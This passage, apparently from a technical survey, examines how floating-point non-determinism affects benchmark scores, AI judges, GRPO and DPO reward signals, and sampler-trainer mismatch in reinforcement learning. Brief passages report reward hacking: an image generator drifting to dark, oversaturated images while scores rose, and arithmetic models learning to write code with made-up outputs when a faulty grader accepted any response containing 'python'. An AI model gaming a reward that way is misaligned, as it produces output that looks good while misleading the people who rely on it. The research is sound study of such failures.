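To use the formula, a developer has to know c, which can't be worked out from published accuracies. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, give an example from diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in repeated steps instead of writing it token by token. On WinoGrande, a set of two-choice questions, a model called LLaDA had an accuracy of 73.48 per cent regardless of the number of GPUs. But when the researchers compared the settings question by question,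 an average of 0.63 per cent of the answers had changed between right and wrong, and the changes in the two directions cancelled exactly. Changing the number format altered 1 per cent of the answers, but the accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.14 points.

With c, the share of changed answers, at 0.63 per cent for both models, the lead on 1,000 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points, so a tiny lead could be reversed. The identical accuracies alone would hide this, because they suggest that c is zero. To show how stable a leaderboard's order is, its maintainers would have to publish the share of changed answers, or at least keep the individual results so that others could calculate it.

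### Benchmark scores on different machines

Yuan and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score can change with the set-up. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0. Two were reasoning models, which can write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer. The table shows the results for one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on A100 GPUs. AIME'24 is the mathematics competition with 30 problems, and MATH500 is the set of 500 problems mentioned earlier.

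| GPUs and batch size | AIME'24 solved, BF16 | AIME'24 solved, FP32 | MATH500 accuracy, BF16 | MATH500 accuracy, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPUs, batch of 8 | 14 | 13 | 87.0% | 86.8% |
| 2 GPUs, batch of 16 | 14 | 13 | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| 2 GPUs, batch of 32 | 11 | 13 | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| 4 GPUs, batch of 8 | 13 | 13 | 85.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 GPUs, batch of 16 | 16 | 13 | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 GPUs, batch of 32 | 14 | 13 | 87.0% | 87.0% |

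In BF16, the reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems. Neither larger batches nor more GPUs consistently raised or lowered its accuracy. Over all 12 set-ups, including a second type of GPU, the accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points, about the same as if each problem had been decided by a coin toss. The model's answers were so long that nearly every one diverged between runs, and from then on each run was practically a new attempt at the problem. The two models that don't reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points on the same problems.

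The length of the answers varied even more. For a typical AIME problem, the length of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answer had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the 12 set-ups in BF16 and zero in FP32. For Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't reason at length, the standard deviation in BF16 was 211 tokens. Yuan and colleagues point out that this is a problem for research on making reasoning shorter, where answer length is the result being measured. A method that appeared to shorten answers by 1,000 tokens per problem on 30 problems might have had no effect.

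The data show a change in ranking, but only between two versions of one model. If a leaderboard listed the BF16 and FP32 versions as separate entries, the BF16 version would rank higher on AIME'24 in four of the six set-ups, tie in one and rank lower in one. On MATH500 it would rank higher in two, lower in three and tie in one. A rival model that reliably solved 13 AIME problems would also change places with the BF16 version, and the published ranking would depend on which machine was used.

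The four models' scores were too far apart for their ranking to change. Yuan and colleagues also had each model answer every AIME problem 64 times at temperature 0.7 and averaged the results. Across all batch sizes, GPU counts and number formats, one reasoning model scored 53 to 56 per cent and the other 41 to 45 per cent, while the remaining two models scored about 11 and 4 per cent. The three reward models that RewardBench's maintainers tested at different batch sizes also kept their order, despite the faults in the software.

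Averaging over 64 answers per problem instead of 16 reduced the standard deviation of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's BF16 score across the set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4. It is hard to accept Yuan and colleagues' view that most of this variation comes from limited precision, because with 64 answers the FP32 scores varied more than the BF16 scores, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points with that many answers to 30 problems, so rounding may account for little of the variation.

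### Drift in the judge and in the models it judges

A computer program can check the answer to a maths problem, so those results contain only the drift of the model being tested. When an AI judge scores the answers, the results also contain the judge's drift. A developer can separate the two in three steps.

1. Generate every model's responses once and store them.
2. Have the judge score the stored responses in batches of several sizes. The responses are now fixed, so any change comes from the judge.
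3. Generate the responses again in other batches, and score both sets with batch-invariant kernels. The judge now gives identical texts identical verdicts, so any change starts with the judged models.

The third step needs an open-weight judge. With a hosted judge, a developer can only score each response many times and compare the averages.

A verdict that changes in the third step may still be due more to the judge than to the model. In Kadadekar's first study, most of the apparent changes were refusals that the chatbot had reworded and the scorer had misread. The rewording was harmless, and the labels changed only because the scorer was sensitive to wording. A better scorer would have prevented those changes without any work on the arithmetic.

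Changes in the judged models' responses probably affect rankings more than changes in the judge's verdicts. When a developer generates the responses again, more than half may differ somewhere, while a judge that is given stored responses and returns a short verdict seems to change its verdict on about 2 per cent of them at most. This can matter for models with close scores, such as two in *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026). The paper tested 34 models on 9,045 questions that ask for a list of facts, with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B judging each item. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 20.4 out of 100 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 20.3.

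Suppose the responses are fixed and the judge's drift moves the scores of 1 in 100 questions by 30 points, up or down at random. One model's lead over another then has a standard deviation of 0.045 points. If the true lead is 0.1 points, the models swap places in about 1 in 80 re-scorings. If both models instead answer again, and the scores of 1 in 5 questions move by 30 points, the standard deviation rises to 0.2 and the models swap places about 3 times in 10. The size of the changes is a guess in both cases, but the comparison suggests that storing the responses does more to keep a leaderboard's order stable than making the judge reproducible.

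Replacing the judge changes scores more than either. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had three smaller judges rescore one model's responses, and the average difference between two judges' scores for the same question was as large as 2.4 points. A difference of that size could reverse a lead many times larger than 0.1 if it shifted two models' scores in opposite directions, but it would cancel out if it shifted both equally. The researchers rescored only one model, so we can't tell from their results which would happen.

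In head-to-head comparisons, the judge's variation has more influence. Yagubyan warns that at temperature 1 it could reverse a gap of 10 points on a benchmark of 100 questions with "non-trivial probability". A rough calculation from the study's figures shows how often this might happen. If GPT-4o-mini's verdicts vary as they did on the 29 questions, and one model should win 55 comparisons to the other's 45, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about 3, and the weaker model would come out ahead in roughly one run in 25. At the same judge's temperature 0 disagreement rate, this would happen at most about once in 1,000 runs. For this judge, turning off random sampling removes most of the risk, whatever causes the remaining variation.

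## What a small reward error does to the policy update

In reinforcement learning, a reward error can matter even if it doesn't flip a label or verdict. The same error can be negligible for one prompt but dominate the update for another whose scores are closer together.

### One BF16 step in a group of eight

Suppose a policy writes eight equally good responses to a prompt. A BF16 reward model gives seven of them 4.0 and the eighth 4.03125, one step higher, only because the eighth went through in a batch of a different size. The mean is 4.0039 and the standard deviation is 0.0103, so GRPO computes

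advantage of the eighth response = (4.03125 − 4.0039) / 0.0103 ≈ +2.65

advantage of each other response = (4.0 − 4.0039) / 0.0103 ≈ −0.38

If the eighth response had scored 7.0, three points above the rest, the advantages would be the same, because the gap appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels out. With exact arithmetic, all eight scores would tie, every advantage would be zero, and the rewards for this prompt would not change the policy. The rounding error therefore pushes the policy towards an arbitrary response as strongly as a real three-point gap would.

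Most programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) uses 0.000001, while *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.0001. The table shows the eighth response's advantage with each constant.

| Gap between the eighth score and the rest | Constant 0.000001 | Constant 0.0001 |
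|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2.65 | 2.65 |
| 0.03125 (one BF16 step) | 2.65 | 2.62 |
| 0.0039 (one FP16 step) | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| 0.0016 (largest drift in Pulipaka and colleagues' FP32 test) | 2.64 | 2.23 |
| 0.0000005 (one FP32 step) | 0.36 | 0.004 |

The constant noticeably shrinks the advantages only when it is at least about as large as the standard deviation. To halve them in the BF16 example, it would have to be about 0.01, which is 100 times the larger value here.

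Most groups are not tied, and real differences between the responses then dilute the error. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat each score as a true value plus noise. If the true values in a group have variance V and the noise has variance τ², the variance of the scores is about V + τ², and GRPO rescales it to 1. It follows that

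share of the advantages' variance that is noise ≈ τ² / (V + τ²)

A rough estimate of BF16 drift for scores between 4 and 8 is τ = 0.04. At that level, noise accounts for 0.16 per cent of the variance in scores if the true scores have a standard deviation of 1, 14 per cent if it is 0.1, and half if it is 0.04. The noise is therefore a problem only for prompts whose responses score almost the same, which may become more common late in training.

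Rewards of 0 or 1 don't have this problem. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) points out that when a group of up to 16 responses contains both right and wrong answers, its rewards have a standard deviation of at least 0.24. For groups of eight, Li, Jiang and colleagues calculate that dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of mixed groups by a factor of at most 1.51. The standard deviation of a reward model's continuous scores has no such lower limit.

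### Evidence from other noisy rewards

Gwak and Ritter tested a case resembling the tied group. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition maths problems without showing it the answers. A response earned +1 if it agreed with the majority of the eight responses and −1 if it didn't. Responses that agreed also had their reward adjusted by up to 0.05 in either direction, which is small compared with the gap of 2 between +1 and −1. When all eight responses agree, their rewards differ only by this adjustment, and the division turns it into full-size advantages.

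A control run used random numbers for the adjustment, which is roughly what rounding would do to a tied group. The resulting model averaged 26.0 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 25.5 per cent after training without an adjustment and 25.9 per cent before training. The random adjustments did no visible harm, but this was a mild test because training lasted only two passes through the 30 problems, and the eight responses probably seldom all agreed on problems this hard.

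Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, blame the division for reward hacking in image generation. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with reward models that score one image at a time, and the scores kept rising while the images got worse. The images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style with one reward model and became badly oversaturated after about 160 steps with another. Images made from the same prompt often had nearly identical scores, and the division magnified the small gaps into what the researchers call an "illusory advantage".

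Their remedy is to compare the images in pairs and use each image's win rate as its reward. With a reward model built for such comparisons, the score on their own benchmark rose from 63.6 to 69.5. Converting the scores of one of the original reward models into win rates also greatly reduced the darkening, but raised the benchmark score only to 64.3.

That second test fits their explanation poorly. Eight different scores always give win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, whether the scores span three points or three thousandths of a point, so win rates also magnify tiny gaps. They may instead help by limiting the credit for one unusually high score. With eight different scores, the best image's advantage is always 1.53, while raw scores can take it up to 2.65. Win rates would not help in the BF16 example, where the eighth response wins all its comparisons, the others win none, and the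 advantages are again +2.65 and −0.38.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested GRPO's division by the standard deviation more directly, by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without it. The two runs were otherwise identical, using 10,000 user prompts, eight responses per prompt and a Bradley–Terry reward model.

| Measure | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 48.7% | 52.6% |
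| Arena-Hard win rate, creative writing | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Distinct responses on NoveltyBench | 2.08 | 2.28 |

Both quality and diversity improved, but the model had produced 5.28 distinct responses before training, so it regained little of the diversity it had lost. The researchers trained one model per method, and repeated runs of the same method might differ by a few points. Removing the division also changes the overall size of the updates, which could explain part of the gain. Removing it made little difference with 0-or-1 rewards on maths problems, as the theory predicts.

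In both experiments, the noise consists mostly of the reward model's mistakes, which would remain even if the arithmetic were exact, so neither experiment isolates the effect of rounding. A reward model that scores dark images too high will do so in every batch, so a policy can learn to make them. Rounding errors are much smaller and may change whenever the batch does.

Other studies disagree about how much the division matters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found that a model improved faster and reached a higher peak without it. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that removing it made training more stable when the rewards were highly concentrated, for example on easy problems. But *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, found no significant difference between dividing within each group, dividing within a larger batch and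 not dividing. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* found almost identical results with and without the division in simulated control tasks, except in one setting of a pendulum task. In that setting, the division gave as much weight to starting positions where the returns barely varied as to those where there was most to learn.

Li, Jiang and colleagues trained language models to recommend films, rewarding each film by the share of human advisers who had named it. With 40 advisers, a film named by only one earns a reward of 1/40, but the division can magnify that 40 times, giving the film the same advantage as one that all 40 named. One run with these fractional rewards became unstable after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with a control on the length of its lists, did not, and the researchers describe the fortyfold magnification as a worst case.

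### The same error in PPO and DPO

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older method than GRPO, usually compares each response's reward with a prediction from a second network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that PPO programs then commonly rescale the advantages using the mean and standard deviation of a batch covering many prompts. If that standard deviation is 1, an extra BF16 step raises the eighth response's advantage by about 0.03. In GRPO, the same step opened a gap of 3.02 between the eighth response and the rest, almost a hundred times as large.

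This protection depends on how varied the batch is. Many PPO programs compute the standard deviation over a small part of the batch, which makes the estimate noisy. If a policy has improved until nearly all its responses score alike, the standard deviation may be small even over a large batch. Still, unlike GRPO, PPO doesn't scale a prompt with tied responses by that prompt's own standard deviation.

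DPO doesn't use reward scores during training, so drift in a reward model can affect it only through the choice of preferred responses. Gwak and Ritter required a minimum gap between the scores of two responses before they made them a training pair, which works like a tie band. But DPO has a rounding problem of its own. For a preferred response A and a rejected response B, it computes

h = β × [(log π(A) − log π_ref(A)) − (log π(B) − log π_ref(B))]

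loss = log(1 + e^−h)

Here π(A) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole of response A, π_ref(A) is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to it, and β is a constant, often 0.1. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small errors in the tokens' values add up.

*Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, reports that two programs computed log-probabilities for Qwen3-4B that differed by an average of 0.0122 per token in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. Suppose a DPO program has BF16 errors of 0.0122 per token. If their signs are random, they add up to about 0.0122 × √500 = 0.27 over 500 tokens. For two responses of that length, h changes by about 0.04, and the strength of the push towards A moves from 0.50 to 0.49 or 0.51.

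Errors that all have the same sign are more serious. If A has 500 tokens and B has 300, the errors from 200 tokens remain after the subtraction. They change h by 0.24, which moves the push to 0.44 or 0.56. A consistent error per token would therefore make DPO treat long and short responses differently.

These errors largely cancel when one program runs both models on the same batches. At the start of training the two models are identical, so their rounding errors are identical and h is exactly zero. The cancellation weakens as their weights move apart. Some developers save memory and computation by running the reference model once and storing its log-probabilities. If that run used a different batch size, number format or program, the two models' errors differ even at the first step. A developer can check for this mismatch before the first update, when the loss for every pair should be log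 2, or about 0.693, if dropout is off. Any deviation from that value measures the mismatch. No published study appears to have measured how much the mismatch affects DPO.

### Random errors and consistent ones

The lasting damage from a reward error depends largely on whether it favours one kind of response. If rounding picks a random false winner in each tied group, the effects on the policy mostly cancel over many groups, leaving only gradient noise that slows learning. If the false winner is always the longest response, the effects accumulate and push the policy toward longer responses.

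Experiments with much larger errors support the distinction between random and systematic ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models on arithmetic and corrupted the program that marked their answers. When the program randomly rejected right answers or accepted wrong ones, at rates of 20 or 50 per cent, training was slower but reached a similar accuracy. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up outputs, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Accepting both answers that were slightly too high and answers that were slightly too low did less harm than accepting only one kind, even though the program that accepted both made more mistakes at first.

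Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reach the same conclusion from a review of 58 studies: the structure of an error matters more than its rate. For random errors in pass-or-fail rewards, they describe a simple rule in which the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

If rounding made a judge accept 2 per cent of wrong answers and reject 2 per cent of right ones, J would be 0.96, so learning would be about 4 per cent slower. This relationship between J and learning speed is only approximate. In one study, reversing the rewards for 40 per cent of questions lowered a Qwen model's final accuracy by less than 4 points, but a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent were reversed. In another, errors that affected single responses did more damage than errors that affected whole groups. Rounding errors can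 affect single responses, so a model that tolerates errors shared by a group may not tolerate rounding errors.

Sorting batches by length could make rounding favour long or short responses here, as it could in preference labels. If a group has four long and four short responses of equal quality, and the shape used for long batches adds one BF16 step to their scores, GRPO gives every long response an advantage of +1 and every short one −1. Repeated across tied groups, this gradually teaches the policy to write longer responses. A consistent effect of padding would do the same.

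Such a drift remains hypothetical, and its effect would be limited. In a group whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, the same BF16 step shifts the advantages by only about 0.03, so a real difference in quality would easily outweigh it. The average padding effect that Huang and colleagues measured, −0.00054, would be smaller still. A length bias from rounding would therefore act mainly on responses that the reward model scores about equally. Mixing long and short responses in each batch makes the errors less dependent on length, but gives up the speed gained by sorting.

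### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group's mean and leave out the division. Gupta and Joshi note that a variant called Dr. GRPO does this. In the BF16 example, the advantages become +0.027 and −0.004, about a hundred times smaller than before. The developer then has to choose the scale of the updates by hand. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, for example, multiplies all advantages by 6. However, Li, Jiang and colleagues got better results with the division in their smallest model.

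A compromise is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. *TRiMS* (2026) adopts this to stop groups with few successes from producing disproportionately large updates. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes GRPO behave more like PPO in this respect and shrinks the BF16 error to about 0.03 if that standard deviation is 1.

Another option is to set a minimum for the denominator:

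advantage(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's scores) / max(standard deviation, minimum)

Some programs already skip groups whose scores are all identical, but a single rounding error is enough to get a tied group past that filter. A useful minimum has to be well above the drift. With a drift of 0.04 and a minimum of 0.4, rounding typically changes an advantage by at most about 0.1, and the false winner in the example gets +0.07 instead of +2.65. This follows from the arithmetic, but none of these studies tests it. The minimum also makes the policy learn less from groups with small but genuine differences.

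Running the whole reward model in FP32 makes the errors smaller, but the division can still magnify them. If a tied group has independent errors of 0.00001, the typical drift in FP32 token scores, a constant of 0.000001 in the denominator barely reduces the advantages, while a constant of 0.0001 makes them about eleven times smaller. FP32 therefore works best with a larger constant. When responses match word for word, it is even simpler to score the text once and give every copy the same score.

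*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) groups scores into a few levels, so that responses of similar quality get exactly the same reward. The paper argues that reward models are oversensitive, giving very different scores to equally good answers; it does not address rounding. When the question was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both had won titles there that year.

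Their method has three steps for each group of responses.

1. The program scores each response four times with dropout on, at a rate of 2 per cent. The variation between the scores shows how uncertain the reward model is.
2. It estimates the probability that two responses differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and puts responses in the same cluster if that probability is high enough for every pair in it.
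3. It ranks the clusters by their mean score and uses the rank as the reward.

One test has several equally correct answers per question. The share of pairs of equally good answers that got the same score, within a small tolerance, rose from 42 to 53 per cent for one reward model and from 41 to 79 per cent for another. In exchange, the share of real differences that the second model recognised fell from 97 to 83 per cent.

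The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four reward models in two training settings and tested it on three benchmarks. Grouped rewards gave better results in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14. GRPO took 15 per cent longer. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because each comparison used only three runs and any gain above one standard deviation counted as an improvement. In one of the 14 comparisons with no significant difference, the average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 per cent because one of the three runs failed.

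Grouping scores into levels would remove the effect of nearly all rounding errors, since the tolerances for three of the reward models were 5 or 10 points, which is hundreds of BF16 steps. But an error can still move a score across the edge of a level, just as it can with a tie band. If seven of eight responses fall in one level and a rounding error moves the eighth into the level above, GRPO again gives it an advantage of +2.65. This should be rare with levels so wide. Random dropout probably moves more responses between levels than rounding does, so a developer who wants repeatable rewards would also have to fix the dropout seed.

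### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have changed only the reward model's arithmetic and compared the resulting policies. The nearest studies vary the precision of other parts of the system. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school maths with 4-bit numbers in different parts of the system. Accuracy stayed within a point of the BF16 result of 87.0 per cent when only the trainer used 4-bit numbers, but fell to 78.0 or 50.6 per cent, depending on the format, when only the sampler did. Changing one part at a time showed where the loss of accuracy came from, and the same approach would work for a reward model.

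A sensible first step, which takes little extra compute, is to score every response in an ordinary GRPO run a second time with batch-invariant FP32 arithmetic. The developer can then compute advantages from both sets of scores but train only on the ordinary ones. Comparing the two sets of advantages would show how often drift creates a large false advantage and whether it favours long responses.

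The full experiment would start every run with the same policy and prompts and use batch-invariant arithmetic in the sampler and trainer, so that only the reward scores differ between runs.

| Reward scores | What the run would test |
|---|---|
| FP32, batch-invariant | Reference |
| BF16, batch-invariant | Coarse rounding without drift |
| BF16, ordinary kernels, batches sorted by length | Drift as it occurs in practice |
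| BF16, batch-invariant, plus the measured drift shuffled among each group's responses | Drift of the same size, but unrelated to the response |

Gwak and Ritter propose a similar shuffle for their own adjustments, because it keeps the size of the differences and changes only which responses they apply to. Each version should run both with and without the division. If amplification is the problem, drift should do more harm with the division than without it.

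Each version needs many runs with different seeds, because one changed score can make two runs diverge, and their final policies will then differ even if drift does no harm on average. If the final win rates of identical set-ups vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, ten runs per version would reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more. The developer should measure quality with something other than the reward model used in training, and record the length and variety of the responses. If the runs with batches sorted by length ended with longer or shorter responses than the runs with shuffled drift, rounding would have given the policy an unintended preference for that length.

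## Whether sampler and trainer must agree bit for bit

Reinforcement learning can go wrong even if every reward score is exact. The sampler, which writes the responses, and the trainer, which computes the updates, usually calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same weights. Some researchers blame this mismatch for runs in which a model's accuracy suddenly collapses, and want the two programs to agree bit for bit. Others correct the update for the mismatch instead, or switch to a number format that rounds less.

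### Two probabilities for one token

Developers optimise the sampler and the trainer for different jobs. A sampler such as vLLM adds one token at a time to many responses and reuses stored attention keys and values. A trainer processes the tokens of finished responses in parallel, uses different kernels, and often splits the model across GPUs differently. Each of these differences can change the order in which numbers are added.

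*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B in BF16. On a competition problem, the sampler generated "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The sampler and trainer nearly agreed at most of these words. After "states", however, the trainer's most likely continuation, at 56 per cent, was a colon and a line break rather than "that".

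The usual measure of the mismatch is the per-token error:

error = log(trainer's probability) − log(sampler's probability)

An error of 0.01 means that the trainer's probability is about 1 per cent higher than the sampler's. When Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, the average size of the error was small in every batch, but the largest errors were close to 1, so the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7. In a run of the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, Zhu and colleagues found that the sampler and the trainer disagreed on 88 per cent of tokens.

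Matching most of the settings barely reduces the difference between sampler and trainer. Zhu and colleagues changed one setting of a program at a time, such as the batch size or the way it divides a long text, and each change produced 95 to 99 per cent of the full difference. They also took two runs that matched in every bit and changed a single number in one token's input by one rounding step. On later tokens, the runs then differed by 69 to 91 per cent of the full difference. The change spreads to every later token through attention and can alter which experts the model selects, so one rounding difference has almost as large an effect as many. Anyone who tries to match sampler and trainer therefore has good reason to match them bit for bit. A finer number format may still help, because it makes each rounding step smaller.

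### How a one-sided error adds up

Negative errors are more common than positive ones, which keeps the two from mostly cancelling over a long response. The sampler chooses the tokens, so it more often picks those to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does, and the error on those tokens is negative.

Suppose there are two possible next tokens. The sampler gives A 51 per cent and B 49 per cent, while the trainer gives each 50 per cent. The error is −0.0198 if the sampler picks A and +0.0202 if it picks B, so the average is

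0.51 × (−0.0198) + 0.49 × 0.0202 ≈ −0.0002

In general, the average error equals minus the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) from the sampler to the trainer. The KL divergence is never negative, so this part of the error has the same sign at every position. Here it is only a hundredth of the typical error in size, but over T tokens it grows to 0.0002 × T, while the random part typically grows to 0.02 × √T. After 100 tokens, the two are 0.02 and 0.2, and after 10,000 tokens, both are 2.

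The one-sided part was relatively larger in the run that Zhu and colleagues measured, at 7 to 10 per cent of the average size of the error during normal training. Over long responses, the accumulated error was typically three times as large as when both programs only reread finished text and neither chose the tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, put the average one-sided error at 0.0008 nats per token for a 7-billion-parameter model with vLLM in BF16. Over 10,000 tokens that comes to 8 nats. The trainer would then typically give the response only about a three-thousandth of the probability that the sampler gave it, so in effect it learns from text that a slightly different policy generated.

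This matters because the update relies on tokens being drawn with the trainer's probabilities for irrelevant pushes to cancel out. In the example, suppose A and B are equally good and the response has an advantage of +1 either way. The update pushes A's token score up by 0.5 each time the sampler picks A and down by 0.5 each time it picks B. If the trainer chose the tokens, these pushes would cancel out on average. With the sampler's choices, an average push of 0.01 towards A remains, although A is no better than B. With an advantage of −1, the leftover push is away from A. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call it the drift of the update, but the term "leftover push" avoids confusion with score drift.

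Whether such a push matters depends on its size relative to what the model is supposed to learn. Zhu and colleagues compared tokens about which the model was equally uncertain and found that the typical error was 65 to 96 per cent as large as the change one update makes to a token's log-probability.

### Training runs with identical bits

Nearly all the experiments on this question use maths problems whose answers a program can check. They involve no reward model, so they show how the policy's arithmetic affects training but don't measure drift in reward scores.

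In an early comparison that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025, the reward collapsed partway through training when the lab left the mismatch between sampler and trainer uncorrected. Training went smoothly both when the two were bitwise identical and when the lab kept the mismatch but reweighted the tokens to correct for it. The experiment therefore showed that mismatch can be harmful, but gave little reason to prefer bitwise agreement to a correction.

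Zhong and colleagues tested larger models and longer runs. They built VeXact, a sampler that shares the trainer's model code and uses batch-invariant kernels, so that the sampler and trainer give every token the same probability. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with REINFORCE, a simple method that uses each batch of responses for only one update. Responses could be up to 20,480 tokens long. With vLLM as the sampler, the model improved at first but got worse after step 280. Its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 on the training problems and from 0.293 to 0.067 on the validation set, AIME 2024. With VeXact, the rewards kept rising and reached 0.753 in training and 0.534 in validation.

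Most developers use PPO or GRPO, which make several updates from one batch. These methods compare each token's current probability with its old one, from when the sampler wrote the response:

ratio = current probability / old probability

The program limits the effect of ratios far from 1, so no update moves the policy too far. The current probability always comes from the trainer. A developer can either have the trainer recompute the old probability or use the one the sampler recorded.

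Both options failed when Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. When the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the training reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after step 1,665. When the trainer used the sampler's recorded probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it remained near 0.93.

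If the trainer recomputes the old probability, the ratio leaves out the mismatch, because it compares the trainer's new result only with the trainer's own old one. Zhong and colleagues found that this skewed the update in opposite directions for good and bad responses, and that the effect was larger for bad ones. Using the sampler's record gives the right old probability, but the trainer still adjusts the weights using its own arithmetic, and the change may not carry over to the sampler. In the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3 per cent of tokens moved in the wrong direction, becoming more likely when their advantage was negative or less likely when it was positive, compared with none under VeXact. The figure reflects only the direction of each change, so many of the wrong changes may have been tiny.

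A developer watching the usual warning signs could miss the problem. In the run with recomputed probabilities, the distance between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. That measure also compares the trainer only with itself, and comparing the sampler directly with the trainer works better. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the mismatch between the two began to rise 12 to 28 steps before the score changed.

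In that experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B both with UniMatch and with the unmodified programs for 300 steps, using 512 problems per step and 16 responses to each. With the unmodified programs, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.3 to 2.2 per cent by the last step. With UniMatch, the model kept improving and ended at 36.7 per cent.

Over the first 120 steps, the two runs' shares of correct responses to the training problems never differed by more than 1.1 percentage points. The unmodified run then fell behind by 0.7 to 1.8 points, and it collapsed only after step 224. By then, the one-sided part had risen from under a tenth of the average error to about half.

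When Zhu and colleagues removed the mismatch, the collapse did not happen, which suggests that the mismatch helped to cause it. The failing policy could well explain part of the increase in mismatch, since a model that writes strange text may also have more near-ties.

### Correcting the update

A correction accepts that another policy wrote the responses and changes how much each token counts. The standard method is importance weighting, which multiplies a token's contribution by

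weight = trainer's probability / sampler's probability

In the example with A and B, the weights are 0.98 for A and 1.02 for B. The sampler picks A 51 per cent of the time, and 0.51 × 0.98 = 0.50, so A counts as much as it would if it were sampled with the trainer's probabilities, and the leftover push disappears.

Importance weights correct for the mismatch between sampler and trainer, but a few of them can be very large. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.1 per cent and the trainer gives it 5 per cent, the weight is 50, and that one token can dominate the update. Developers therefore cap the weights, often at 2, which brings back some of the bias.

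Weighting each token separately also leaves a subtler error. Suppose the sampler begins a proof with "Let" slightly more often than the trainer would. The weight corrects the choice of "Let", but the next 2,000 tokens still follow "Let" too often. To correct that, the program has to multiply the weights over the whole response. If every token in a 1,000-token response had a weight of 1.01, the product would be about 21,000. Small differences per token therefore make the weights for whole responses extremely uneven, which slows learning.

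Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw this trade-off in practice in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a good method should eventually get nearly all of them right. They used two training programs, VeRL and Oat, so that a fault in one wouldn't decide the result. In BF16, uncorrected GRPO reached 73 per cent accuracy in one program and 84 in the other before it collapsed. With truncated weights for each token, it reached 82 and 88 per cent and then collapsed too. Weighting whole responses, and discarding those with a weight above 3, prevented the collapse, but training was slow and accuracy peaked at 95 per cent.

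Combining corrections works better than using one alone. Zhong and colleagues truncated the weights of individual tokens and also discarded responses whose accumulated mismatch was too large. On Qwen3-1.7B, the result closely followed the VeXact run. Zhu and colleagues combined four corrections on the 30-billion-parameter model, including routing replay, which makes the trainer use the same experts as the sampler. They started from step 200 of the unmodified run, shortly before it collapsed, and at step 300 the model scored 35.8 per cent on AIME 2024, close to UniMatch's 36.7. Between 27 and 56 per cent of the mismatch remained. Truncated weights alone delayed the collapse by only 20 steps, and that run ended at 4.0 per cent.

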